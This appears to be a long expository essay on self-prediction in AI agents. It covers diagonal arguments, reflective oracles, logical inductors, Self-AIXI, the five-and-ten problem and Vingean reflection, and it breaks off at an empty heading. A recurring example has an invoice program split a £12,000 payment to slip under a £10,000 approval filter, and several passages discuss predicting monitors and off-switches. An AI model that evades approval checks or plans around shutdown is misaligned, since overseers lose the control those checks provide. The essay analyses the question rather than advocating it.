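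Rummens and Cuypers are right about the box, but an observer inside the universe can also predict what it will do. Someone in the next room who sees which button the predictor presses can write down the correct colour and keep it secret. Takács gives the example of a person who correctly predicts how Jacob will vote and posts him the prediction, which Jacob reads only after voting. Rummens and Cuypers accept that secret predictions can succeed. A predictor inside the universe therefore can't correctly announce everything, but being inside doesn't make any particular event unpredictable to everyone there.

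Victor Gijsbers argued in reply that the paradox comes from computability. If a system inside the universe can run the same algorithm as a predictor outside it, the system can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. The predictor therefore can't avoid the paradox by keeping its prediction secret or by being outside the universe. Gijsbers concludes that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem.

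Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but calls its conditions artificial. He also denies that it explains every case, because the outcome is fully decidable in some clear examples of the paradox. The box with two lights, for example, has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, and anyone who knows the input can work out the output. An outside predictor could also switch to another algorithm, and the system in Gijsbers's example could not respond because it has no contact with that predictor.

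Rummens has the better argument. The box and Turing's proof both work by reversing a prediction, but nothing about the box is uncomputable. Takács defends Gijsbers and takes his argument to mean that nobody can ever predict a deterministic system. That claim is far too strong, because Turing's proof shows only that no single method can predict every program. Many deterministic programs are easy to predict, such as one that always prints the same word.

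Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone in the world could know enough to predict everything. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if it is complete, because something missing from it could interfere. No observer inside the world can establish that the list is complete. In special relativity, new influences can always arrive from places too far away to have affected the observer yet.

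In an earlier book, Ismael used counterpredictive devices to argue for Humeanism, the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future, and do not force events to happen. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst defends this earlier solution. If the laws partly depend on what the device will do, a predictor cannot be sure it knows the laws until the device has acted. Dorst also doubts that ignorance of the world's total state can fully explain why prediction fails, since a predictor might guess that state, and we would still need to explain why its guess had to be wrong.

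Other philosophers think there is less to explain. Dorst reports an argument by Garrett and Joaquin that a meeting between a perfect predictor and a working counterpredictive device is just logically impossible, so it needs no explanation. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

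An agent's ability to predict its safeguards depends on how the prediction affects the thing it predicts, an effect Ismael calls interference, and not on who is right about the laws of nature. A predictor also fails on the box when it has read only the box's wiring diagram and knows nothing about distant galaxies.

Interference can also help a prediction come true. If you ask a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael compares a decision to this kind of prediction. An agent that decides to turn left can be right that it will turn left because the decision helps make that true.

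### The cost of predicting a decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, Seth Lloyd (2013) uses diagonalization to study how much computation a prediction takes. His "deciders" are systems that receive a problem and answer yes or no. Each decider has a time limit that depends on the length of its program and of the problem, and a failure to answer in time counts as a no.

With a time limit, anyone can find out what a decider will answer by running it until the limit. The halting problem therefore no longer stands in the way, and what remains is whether some general method could always find the answer within the same limit. Lloyd's proof that no method can do this uses a table of deciders and problems. This example shows the first few entries:

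| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Decider 3 | No | No | **Yes** |

A new decider *g* reverses the entries on the diagonal, so it answers no to problem 1, yes to problem 2 and no to problem 3. Its answer differs from decider 1's on problem 1, from decider 2's on problem 2, and so on, so no row of the table matches *g*.

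Let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the answer that decider *d* gives to problem *k* within the time limit. Deciders and problems are both strings of bits, so a decider's own program can also serve as a problem. The definition of *g* is

$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k)$$

If some method could compute every value of *f* within the limit, *g* could use it to answer within the limit too. Then *g* would be one of the deciders in the table, and *f*(*g*, *g*) would equal *g*(*g*). But by definition *g*(*g*) is the opposite of *f*(*g*, *g*), which is a contradiction.

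The proof covers all programs that answer yes or no within a given time limit. Any method that correctly predicts all of them must take longer than the limit in some cases. Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can answer questions about themselves, and shows that they cannot always do so within the limit.

Lloyd also concludes more broadly that a decider cannot know its decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe his argument as showing that prediction typically takes longer than deciding. The proof supports neither claim, because it shows only that methods that work for every decider are slow in some cases. If a program calculates for an hour but always answers yes, anyone who notices this can predict its answer immediately. Lloyd himself says that his wife always knew what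 he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe, even though he studied the menu for a long time.

We would need to know more about how a particular agent works to show that it has no shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it without simulating it in nearly full detail. Many processes can be predicted with less detail, as when astronomers predict the orbit of a gas planet without following each of its molecules. Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal computer can reproduce the outputs of most programs only by going through something like their steps.

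Lloyd's result also does not rule out an agent being predicted by a slightly more powerful one. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that a program that takes about *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the size of the input. The more powerful agent only has to avoid revealing its prediction before it comes true.

Ismael objects that the amount of computation required is not the real reason people cannot predict their own decisions. Even if you could simulate your decision in a second, you would know the result before you decided and could use it to decide differently. A faster computer would therefore solve the problem of computation but not the separate problem that a prediction can change the decision.

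### Two conditions, and what they mean for simple safeguards

The contradiction in the diagonal proof arises only if two conditions hold:

- The prediction reaches the predicted system before that system acts. Someone may reveal it, or the system may work it out for itself, as Scriven's agent does.
- The system reacts against the prediction.

A timer that cuts an agent's power at 18:00 meets neither condition. At noon, the agent can predict that its power will go off at 18:00, and the prediction has no effect on the timer. Lloyd's example of such a simple device is a thermostat with two internal states and two outputs, which any more capable computer can predict completely. The diagonal proof gives no reason to expect that an agent will fail to predict its timer, even if the agent cannot predict its own actions in the meantime.

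A fixed filter responds to what the agent does, not to what it predicts. The invoice program's £10,000 approval rule, for example, depends only on the amount of a transfer. But the program's prediction can still affect the result indirectly. If the program predicts that the filter will hold its next payment, it may split the payment into two transfers below the limit. The filter then holds neither transfer, so the prediction is false. This resembles the diagonal proof, except that the program, not the filter, reacts against the prediction.

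The program still knows that the filter would hold the whole payment and let the two smaller ones through, even when it has difficulty predicting which option it will choose.

An off-switch also has a fixed response, since the agent stops if someone presses it. Predicting whether someone will press it can be harder. A later paper, *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael, 2024), distinguishes interference from ignorance and disturbance, and an off-switch can involve all three. If the agent cannot see who is standing near the switch, it is ignorant of something it could learn with a better camera. If it tests the wiring and sets off the switch by accident, it has disturbed what it wanted to measure.

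Interference would occur if the operator read the agent's forecasts and pressed the switch exactly when the agent forecast that she would not. Every forecast she read would then be wrong. But the agent could still learn her rule and use it to plan, and the diagonal proof would not prevent this. An operator who also predicts the agent creates further problems, some of which David Wolpert's theorems on prediction address. A timer or a fixed filter does not create these problems because it makes no predictions.

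A fixed filter can still be hard to predict if it runs a large and complicated program. An outside observer with the same computing power would face the same difficulty, so it does not come from the agent having to model itself.

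## How randomised and approximate self-prediction avoids the contradiction

A predictor can avoid the contradiction in the diagonal proof by answering at random, or by improving its estimates forever without giving a final answer. Researchers have used both ideas to design agents that predict themselves. The work on random answers began with a game theory problem about players who try to predict each other.

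### The grain of truth problem

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. The obvious way for a player to predict its opponent is to run the opponent's code, but if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

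A better method of exact prediction would not help. Suppose the first player is certain to choose heads. The second player predicts this and chooses tails. The first player predicts that and also chooses tails, contradicting the assumption. Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, would not help either, because the players would then be programs that use the oracle, and the oracle cannot answer every question about such programs.

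Players might instead learn to predict each other over many rounds. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning each player's prior gives positive probability to how the others actually behave.

This is easy to arrange in small cases. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its own best strategy is also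 of this type, so each player has considered what the other will actually do. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, a player's best strategy is no longer among those considered.

Adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Once player 2 considers player 1's best strategy, player 2's beliefs change, and its best strategy may change. Player 1 may not have considered this new strategy. If we add it to player 1's list, player 1's best strategy may change, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategies of players who consider exactly that set. AIXI does not solve it, because AIXI considers only worlds that a program can compute or approximate from below, and a world containing another AIXI is not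 one of them.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem of mutual prediction with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can use the same device. Each question names a program *M* and a number *p* between 0 and 1, and asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. For programs that always finish and output 0 or 1, the oracle *O* has to follow two rules:

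$$P(M \text{ outputs } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ always answers yes}$$

$$P(M \text{ outputs } 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ always answers no}$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

Suppose a program *M* queries the oracle on whether *M* outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

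1. Suppose 1 − *x* is more than one half. The oracle must then always answer yes, so *x* = 1. But then *M* never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − *x* is less than one half. The oracle must then always answer no, so *x* = 0. But then *M* always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only possibility left is that 1 − *x* is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering yes half the time makes *M* output 1 half the time, as required.

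The only consistent answer is therefore a fair coin flip. If *M* asked about a probability of 0.3 instead, then by the same reasoning the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time, and *M* would output 1 with probability 0.3.

The oracle randomises only when asked about the exact probability. If another program asks whether the original *M* outputs 1 with probability above 0.49, the oracle always answers yes, and for 0.51 it always answers no. A program can find *M*'s probability to any precision by asking about numbers closer and closer to one half. *M* can do this too, so it can determine that it is equally likely to output 0 or 1.

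It is not obvious that one oracle can follow these rules for every program at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that it can with a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a rule must leave something unchanged. For the program *M* above, let *f*(*x*) be the set of answer probabilities that the rules permit if the oracle currently answers yes with probability *x*:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } x < 1/2 \\ [0,1] & \text{if } x = 1/2 \\ \{0\} & \text{if } x > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

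A consistent oracle needs an *x* that belongs to *f*(*x*), and the only such value is one half. If the oracle could answer only with a definite yes or no, the middle line would contain just 0 and 1, and no value of *x* would work.

The full proof does this for all programs together. It uses infinite lists of numbers, each giving the probability of a yes to every question and the probability that each program outputs 1. The numbers in a list must be consistent with each other. For example, if a program begins by tossing a fair coin, its probability of outputting 1 must be the average of the probabilities after heads and after tails. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list meets all these conditions, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

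An agent can use the oracle to choose an action without simulating anyone. Suppose the invoice program can pay now or wait, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues' method has the agent ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{pay}) - u(\text{wait}) + 1}{2}$$

where *u* is the expected utility of each action. If paying is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.5, this probability is 0.65. The agent asks whether it is above one half, gets a definite yes, and pays. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, but then the agent loses nothing by taking either one.

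The environment may contain other agents that choose in the same way. When these agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, and their randomness comes from the oracle. In Matching Pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time.

### Approximating the oracle

The original proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to build one. Leike and colleagues give a procedure for approximating one. They number all possible questions. At stage *k*, the procedure assigns answer probabilities to the first *k* questions, in steps of 1/2^*k*, and runs each program in those questions for at most *k* steps. If the results contradict the assigned answers, it tries others, and if none work, it goes back and changes an earlier stage. Each stage has finitely many options, so the procedure eventually stops changing its answers to any given question, and the answers converge to those of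 a reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle of this kind is therefore limit-computable, but no program can compute it exactly. It also cannot solve the halting problem, because if a program might never output anything, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class of environments that solves the grain of truth problem. The class includes every computable environment, along with environments containing Bayesian agents that learn about the same class.

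Players with a grain of truth can still choose badly if they don't know which game they are playing. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The second always plays heads. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and so wins two rounds in three. It could win every round by always playing heads, but its prior assigns a high probability to never getting a reward again if it changes its pattern, so it never tries. Agents do better if they use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current weight, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. The randomness makes them explore enough to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

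In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extend these results to agents with any finite number of actions. They also give what they regard as the first full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. The strategies are again limit-computable.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class of strategies could have a grain of truth. One, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only takes actions the random strategy might take. Wyeth and colleagues' class contains a random strategy with no such deterministic counterpart. In another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, the players' rewards are changed by small random amounts, so two actions are almost never worth exactly the same. Rational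 players then stop randomising and fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow rewards to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

The solution is idealised because it depends on exact ties between actions. It also requires all the players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They find it more sensible for an agent predicting itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

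### Logical induction

Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but an ordinary computer program can also have consistent beliefs about itself if those beliefs are allowed to improve over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced a method for this. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will do, and updates them at each time step as it does more computation.

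The method treats each probability as a price in a market. A share in a sentence pays £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70p corresponds to a probability of 0.7. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast. The prices must meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A known algorithm produces these prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

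The diagonal problem comes back in this setting as a sentence about its own price. Each day has its own version of the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50p." If the price is 40p, the sentence is true, so a trader can buy a share for 40p and later receive £1. If the price is 60p, the sentence is false, so a trader can sell a share for 60p and never pay anything out. If prices like these kept recurring, traders could make unlimited profits, so the price must approach 50p over time. This is the paradox-resistance theorem, and it also holds for any other threshold between 0 and £1.

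The price involves no random choice and never has to settle at exactly 50p. Each day's sentence is true if that day's price is below 50p and false otherwise. Traders cannot exploit this because their orders must change continuously with the price. No trader can buy a whole share at 49.999p and sell a whole share at 50.001p if the gap between the two prices keeps shrinking.

Most sentences about a logical inductor's beliefs are not paradoxical. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs. For example, if the price of a sentence is 70p, the inductor will in the long run give a probability close to 1 to the claim that this price is between 60p and 80p. It can be wrong about a claim whose boundary is extremely close to the real price, but the range in which this happens shrinks over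 time.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. Even if it currently gives a sentence a low probability, it gives that sentence a probability of roughly 95% or more conditional on its later probability being above 95%.

Again, the exception is a paradoxical sentence, such as one stating that the inductor's future probability for it will be below 0.5. If the inductor conditions on that future probability being exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a very low probability. If it conditions only on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its future probabilities in general and still treat the one for the paradoxical sentence as wrong.

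### Self-AIXI

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions. Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses predictions of its own behaviour to choose its actions.

AIXI's search through possible plans assumes that it will always take the best action. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions from a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy (ζ), which it keeps separate from its mixture about its environment (ξ). Given its history *h*, it chooses the action

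$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where *Q* is the reward that it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Rewards in the distant future count for less.

For example, suppose the invoice program can pay a supplier early, which is worth 5, or keep the money for a bulk purchase next week, which is worth 10 if it makes the purchase and nothing if it doesn't. AIXI would assume that it will make the purchase, so it would value keeping the money at 10. If Self-AIXI thinks it has only a 30% chance of making the purchase, it values keeping the money at 3 and pays early. But if it later learns that it nearly always makes such purchases when it has the money, it may raise this probability to 90%. It then values keeping the money at 9 and no longer pays early.

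As Self-AIXI observes more of its own choices, it can learn that it tends to pick actions with high expected reward, and then predict that it will keep doing so. Catt and colleagues argued that it therefore ends up behaving like AIXI without searching through every possible plan.

Their argument assumed that Self-AIXI's real policy is one of the policies it considers. This is another grain of truth problem, because the real policy depends on the whole set of policies considered. Wyeth and colleagues show that a class of policies with access to a reflective oracle meets this condition. They point out that the convergence argument also needs a technical assumption about how Self-AIXI behaves in situations it does not normally reach, and that nobody has shown this assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids such assumptions by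 making Self-AIXI take a random action a small fraction of the time. With this change, the agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

### Predicting actions and observations together

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study have a single set of beliefs about both themselves and their environment. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a "universe", which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its observations and rewards.

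As with joint AIXI, an agent's own action can therefore tell it something about the world. Let *w*(λ) be the current weight of universe λ, let λ(*a*) be the probability that λ gives to action *a*, and let ρ(*a*) be the probability that the agent's whole mixture gives to it. After taking action *a*, the agent updates the weight to

$$w(\lambda \mid a) = w(\lambda)\,\frac{\lambda(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Suppose the invoice program considers two universes equally likely. In both, it and a supplier's program run similar code. Each program acts promptly 90% of the time in the first universe and 10% of the time in the second. The invoice program therefore starts by assigning a 50% chance that the supplier's program will act promptly. It then pays an invoice promptly, which raises the weight of the first universe from 0.5 to 0.9. Its probability that the supplier's program will act promptly is now 0.9 ×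 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, even if that program has no information about the payment. Self-AIXI would still assign a 50% chance, because it uses its actions only to learn about its own policy.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for these agents. Let υ be the true universe, which includes the agent itself. The theorem requires a constant *C* greater than zero such that, for every finite history *h*,

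$$\rho(h) \ge C\,\upsilon(h)$$

This holds if the true universe is one of the agent's hypotheses, with *C* equal to that hypothesis's starting weight. By the theorem, the agent's predictions about its whole future, including both its own actions and everything it will observe, then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The condition is hard to meet because the true universe depends on the agent's beliefs. Changing the prior may change how the agent acts, which changes the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues also require the agent to give positive probability to every possible history, including those in which it takes actions it would never take. Otherwise it could face the same division of zero by zero as the agent with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. To prevent this, the prior only needs to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

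To meet the main condition, Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions. They also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that considers all computable universes, as well as universes containing agents that use the predictor itself, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its definition is circular, since its predictions depend on programs that depend on its predictions, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor can be consistent and exists. An agent that uses it can have accurate beliefs about itself and about other agents of the same type.

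### What remains uncertain

In these constructions, self-reference makes uncertainty unavoidable only for the contradictory questions, so the rest of an agent's self-model can be accurate. Suppose the invoice program has a reflective oracle and always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts about whether it will pay today. It can still correctly assign probability one half to paying. It can also predict the approval filter accurately, because the filter doesn't reverse any predictions, and it can therefore plan around the filter.

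A safeguard would be unpredictable for this reason only if it acted against predictions of its own behaviour. For example, a monitor could query the oracle on whether the monitor is more likely than not to flag the next payment, and then do the opposite. Even then, the program could correctly predict that the monitor flags half of all payments.

The agent can still be wrong about a safeguard for the ordinary reason that it has never encountered it. The convergence theorems are about what actually happens to the agent. If the invoice program never submits a payment above £10,000, it can learn to predict its own behaviour perfectly and still have false beliefs about what the filter would do with one. Submitting a single payment of £12,000 might correct the mistake. Leike and colleagues make the same point about games, where agents that start without knowing their environment typically don't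 learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

This accuracy is hard to achieve in practice. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, and agents like Self-AIXI also have to weigh infinitely many hypotheses, which would take more memory than any physical agent has. A program can approximate a suitable oracle, but it cannot determine whether its current answer to a question is close to the final one. Logical inductors are computable, but they need more and more time and memory, and the theorems about their self-knowledge don't establish when their beliefs will become accurate.

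## How an agent reasons about choices it cannot yet predict

Most agents have to act without an accurate prediction of their own choice. This ignorance can be useful for a choice the agent is making now, because an agent that knows what it will do may badly misjudge the options it won't take. But for later choices, the agent has to decide whether to rely on its future self without knowing what that self will do.

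### The five-and-ten problem

The agent with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, which had to divide zero by zero, used probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant also describe one that uses logical proofs, and it does no better. Its program and the program for its small universe are both short:

- **Universe:** if the agent takes the 10, output 10. If the agent takes the 5, output 5.
- **Agent:** for a fixed time, search for a proof of a sentence of the form "If I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If a proof turns up with *x* greater than *y*, take the 5. Otherwise take the 10.

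If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though it seems that it would find no such proof and take the ten.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system, such as standard arithmetic, can prove the sentence "If *P* is provable, then *P* is true." Löb's theorem states that the system can then prove *P* itself. With □*P* standing for "*P* is provable", this is

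$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does:

1. Let *C* be a sentence equivalent to "If *C* is provable, then *P*."
2. Suppose *C* is provable. Then the system can prove "If *C* is provable, then *P*." It can also prove that *C* is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of *P*. The system can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves "If *C* is provable, then *P* is provable."
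3. By assumption, the system also proves "If *P* is provable, then *P*." It therefore proves "If *C* is provable, then *P*."
4. That sentence is equivalent to *C*, so the system has proved *C*. By checking this proof it proves "*C* is provable", and with step 3 it proves *P*.

In the five-and-ten problem, let *P* be "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." In formal logic, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The agent then goes wrong as follows:

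1. Suppose *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

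Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no logical error, but the agent believes the ten is worthless only because it is not going to take it, and more thinking does not correct the mistake.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real search must stop at some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's bounded version, which applies when the length limit is large enough. The paper studies a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two copies of this program meet, the theorem has the welcome effect that each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate because they found these proofs.

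The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence is not really trying to maximise anything. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default. An agent that accepts any proof about what both actions lead to, and looks for short proofs first, takes the ten in this simple universe. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated universe that behaves in the same way, the shortest proof may therefore be spurious. In an earlier example by the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the proof that some action is best comes from a malicious program rather than the agent's own search. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and acts on it, with bad results.

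Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the trouble comes from comparing options. An agent that acts once it has proved "If I do this, I reach my goal" is safe from spurious proofs, because it then takes that action, which makes the "if" part true. An agent that looks for the best option has to consider actions it won't take, and so does an agent that abandons a fallback option only for something provably better.

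Suppose the invoice program's fallback is to send a payment of £12,000 to the clerk for approval. The program might find a spurious proof that splitting the payment pays the supplier and that asking the clerk pays nobody. It would then split the payment and never discover that the clerk would have approved it. If splitting were the fallback, a similar proof could make the program ask the clerk. Spurious proofs can therefore lead an agent either around a safeguard or towards it, so a designer can't rely on them for protection.

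### Why some uncertainty is not enough

The obvious remedy is to keep the agent unsure of its choice. Logic-based agents do this with the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. The agent thus applies the method of the diagonal proof to itself, and if its proof system is reliable, it can never prove that it won't take the ten.

Agents that use probabilities need a remedy too. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how the same failure affects an agent that relies on the market prices of a logical inductor. If a trader bets that an action would turn out badly and the agent therefore avoids it, nobody finds out whether the bet was right. The trader therefore loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

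Some uncertainty about the choice prevents the division by zero, but the forecasts can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. It therefore expects going right to end badly, which is why it goes left. Similarly, if the invoice program believed that it would split a payment only when broken, it could expect disaster to follow and would not try to get around the approval rule. Imperfect self-knowledge comes closest here to hiding a way around a safeguard, but the program still has the rule in its model, and a single accidental split that went well would undermine its mistaken belief.

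Designers can cause such accidents deliberately. In epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each available action with some small probability, without being able to predict when, and learns from the results. Those results can still mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or treats it as a one-off, so the candidate could learn that stealing is safe, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

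### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Philosophers have debated whether a person can rationally assign a probability to an action while deciding whether to take it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she can't; in Levi's slogan, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines two of their arguments.

If a person's degrees of belief are tied to the bets she would accept, some bet should reveal how likely she thinks she is to choose tea over coffee. Suppose she slightly prefers coffee, and somebody offers her a £1 ticket that pays £10 if she has tea. She will buy the ticket and have tea, however unlikely she thought that was a moment earlier. Her willingness to bet depends on what she stands to gain, so it does not measure her belief.

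The other argument is that probabilities for one's own options are useless for choosing. The expected utility of an action *a* is

$$V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes and *u* is their utility. The probability of choosing *a* doesn't appear in the formula.

Rabinowicz finds neither argument compelling, and doubts that the thesis would matter much for game theory even if it were true. Levi disagrees with him on both points in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek goes further than Rabinowicz in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejecting the main arguments for the thesis and suggesting several uses for such probabilities. According to Vavova's reply, Hájek holds that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

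The critics have the better case. A bet that changes someone's choice is a poor measure of what she believed, but that doesn't show she believed nothing, just as a thermometer that heats the soup doesn't show that the soup has no temperature. A probability that is no use for choosing may also be useful for something else, such as telling a friend whether to put the kettle on.

Levi and Spohn were still right that deciding is different from predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with a volunteer in a psychology experiment. Neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts, and tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided to take it. A decision also gives her a view of her future, but one based on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. In *Heart of DARCness*,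 Liu and Price argue that the thesis has a valid core and that some of the dispute is about what words like "credence" (degree of belief) mean.

An agent can therefore choose well whether or not it has a probability for its own act. But it needs the other probabilities in the formula, *P*(*o* | *a*), which are its forecasts of what follows from each action, including how overseers will respond, such as what the clerk will do with a payment of £12,000. The usual definition of *P*(*o* | *a*) divides by *P*(*a*), so anyone who rules out probabilities for one's own acts has to treat *P*(*o* | *a*) as basic or define it another way.

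### Vingean reflection

An agent that makes long plans also has to consider choices it will make later, when it knows more or thinks better. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

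An agent's reasoning about choices it cannot yet predict is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, state the underlying principle that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in abstract terms.

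An agent's successor can be its own later self as well as a new machine. Arbital has the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She is relying on thoughts she can't predict, and she wouldn't bother if she expected them to aim at losing. Demski and Garrabrant compare this reliance to a trip to a new city. The traveller plans the driving route but not each step on foot, and trusts her later self to work out the rest.

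Standard decision theory has difficulty describing an agent that cannot yet predict its own choices. The theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so an agent that knows its later self will choose the best action also knows which action that is. A theory of Vingean reflection has to let the agent know the first without knowing the second. In work on the subject, the agent may refer to a successor's actions only in general statements, such as "Whatever action the successor takes, it will first have proved that the action is safe." This statement covers every possible action without predicting any of them.

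Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a formal model. An agent considers an action that will leave it running a policy π′, which may be its old policy or a new one. Its expected utility is

$$EU = P(*)\,EU(*) + \sum_{o} P(o)\,EU(o, \pi'(o))$$

Each *o* is something the later agent may observe, and π′(*o*) is what it will then do. The agent can reason about π′(*o*) through general statements without calculating it. The first term covers the possibility, written \*, that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings breaks down and the agent no longer acts on its observations by following its policy.

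AIXI's assumptions exclude such a breakdown. This model needs only one probability and one value to cover all breakdowns of that kind. The agent can know nothing about its next move and still take account of the chance that somebody will switch it off.

### The Löbian obstacle

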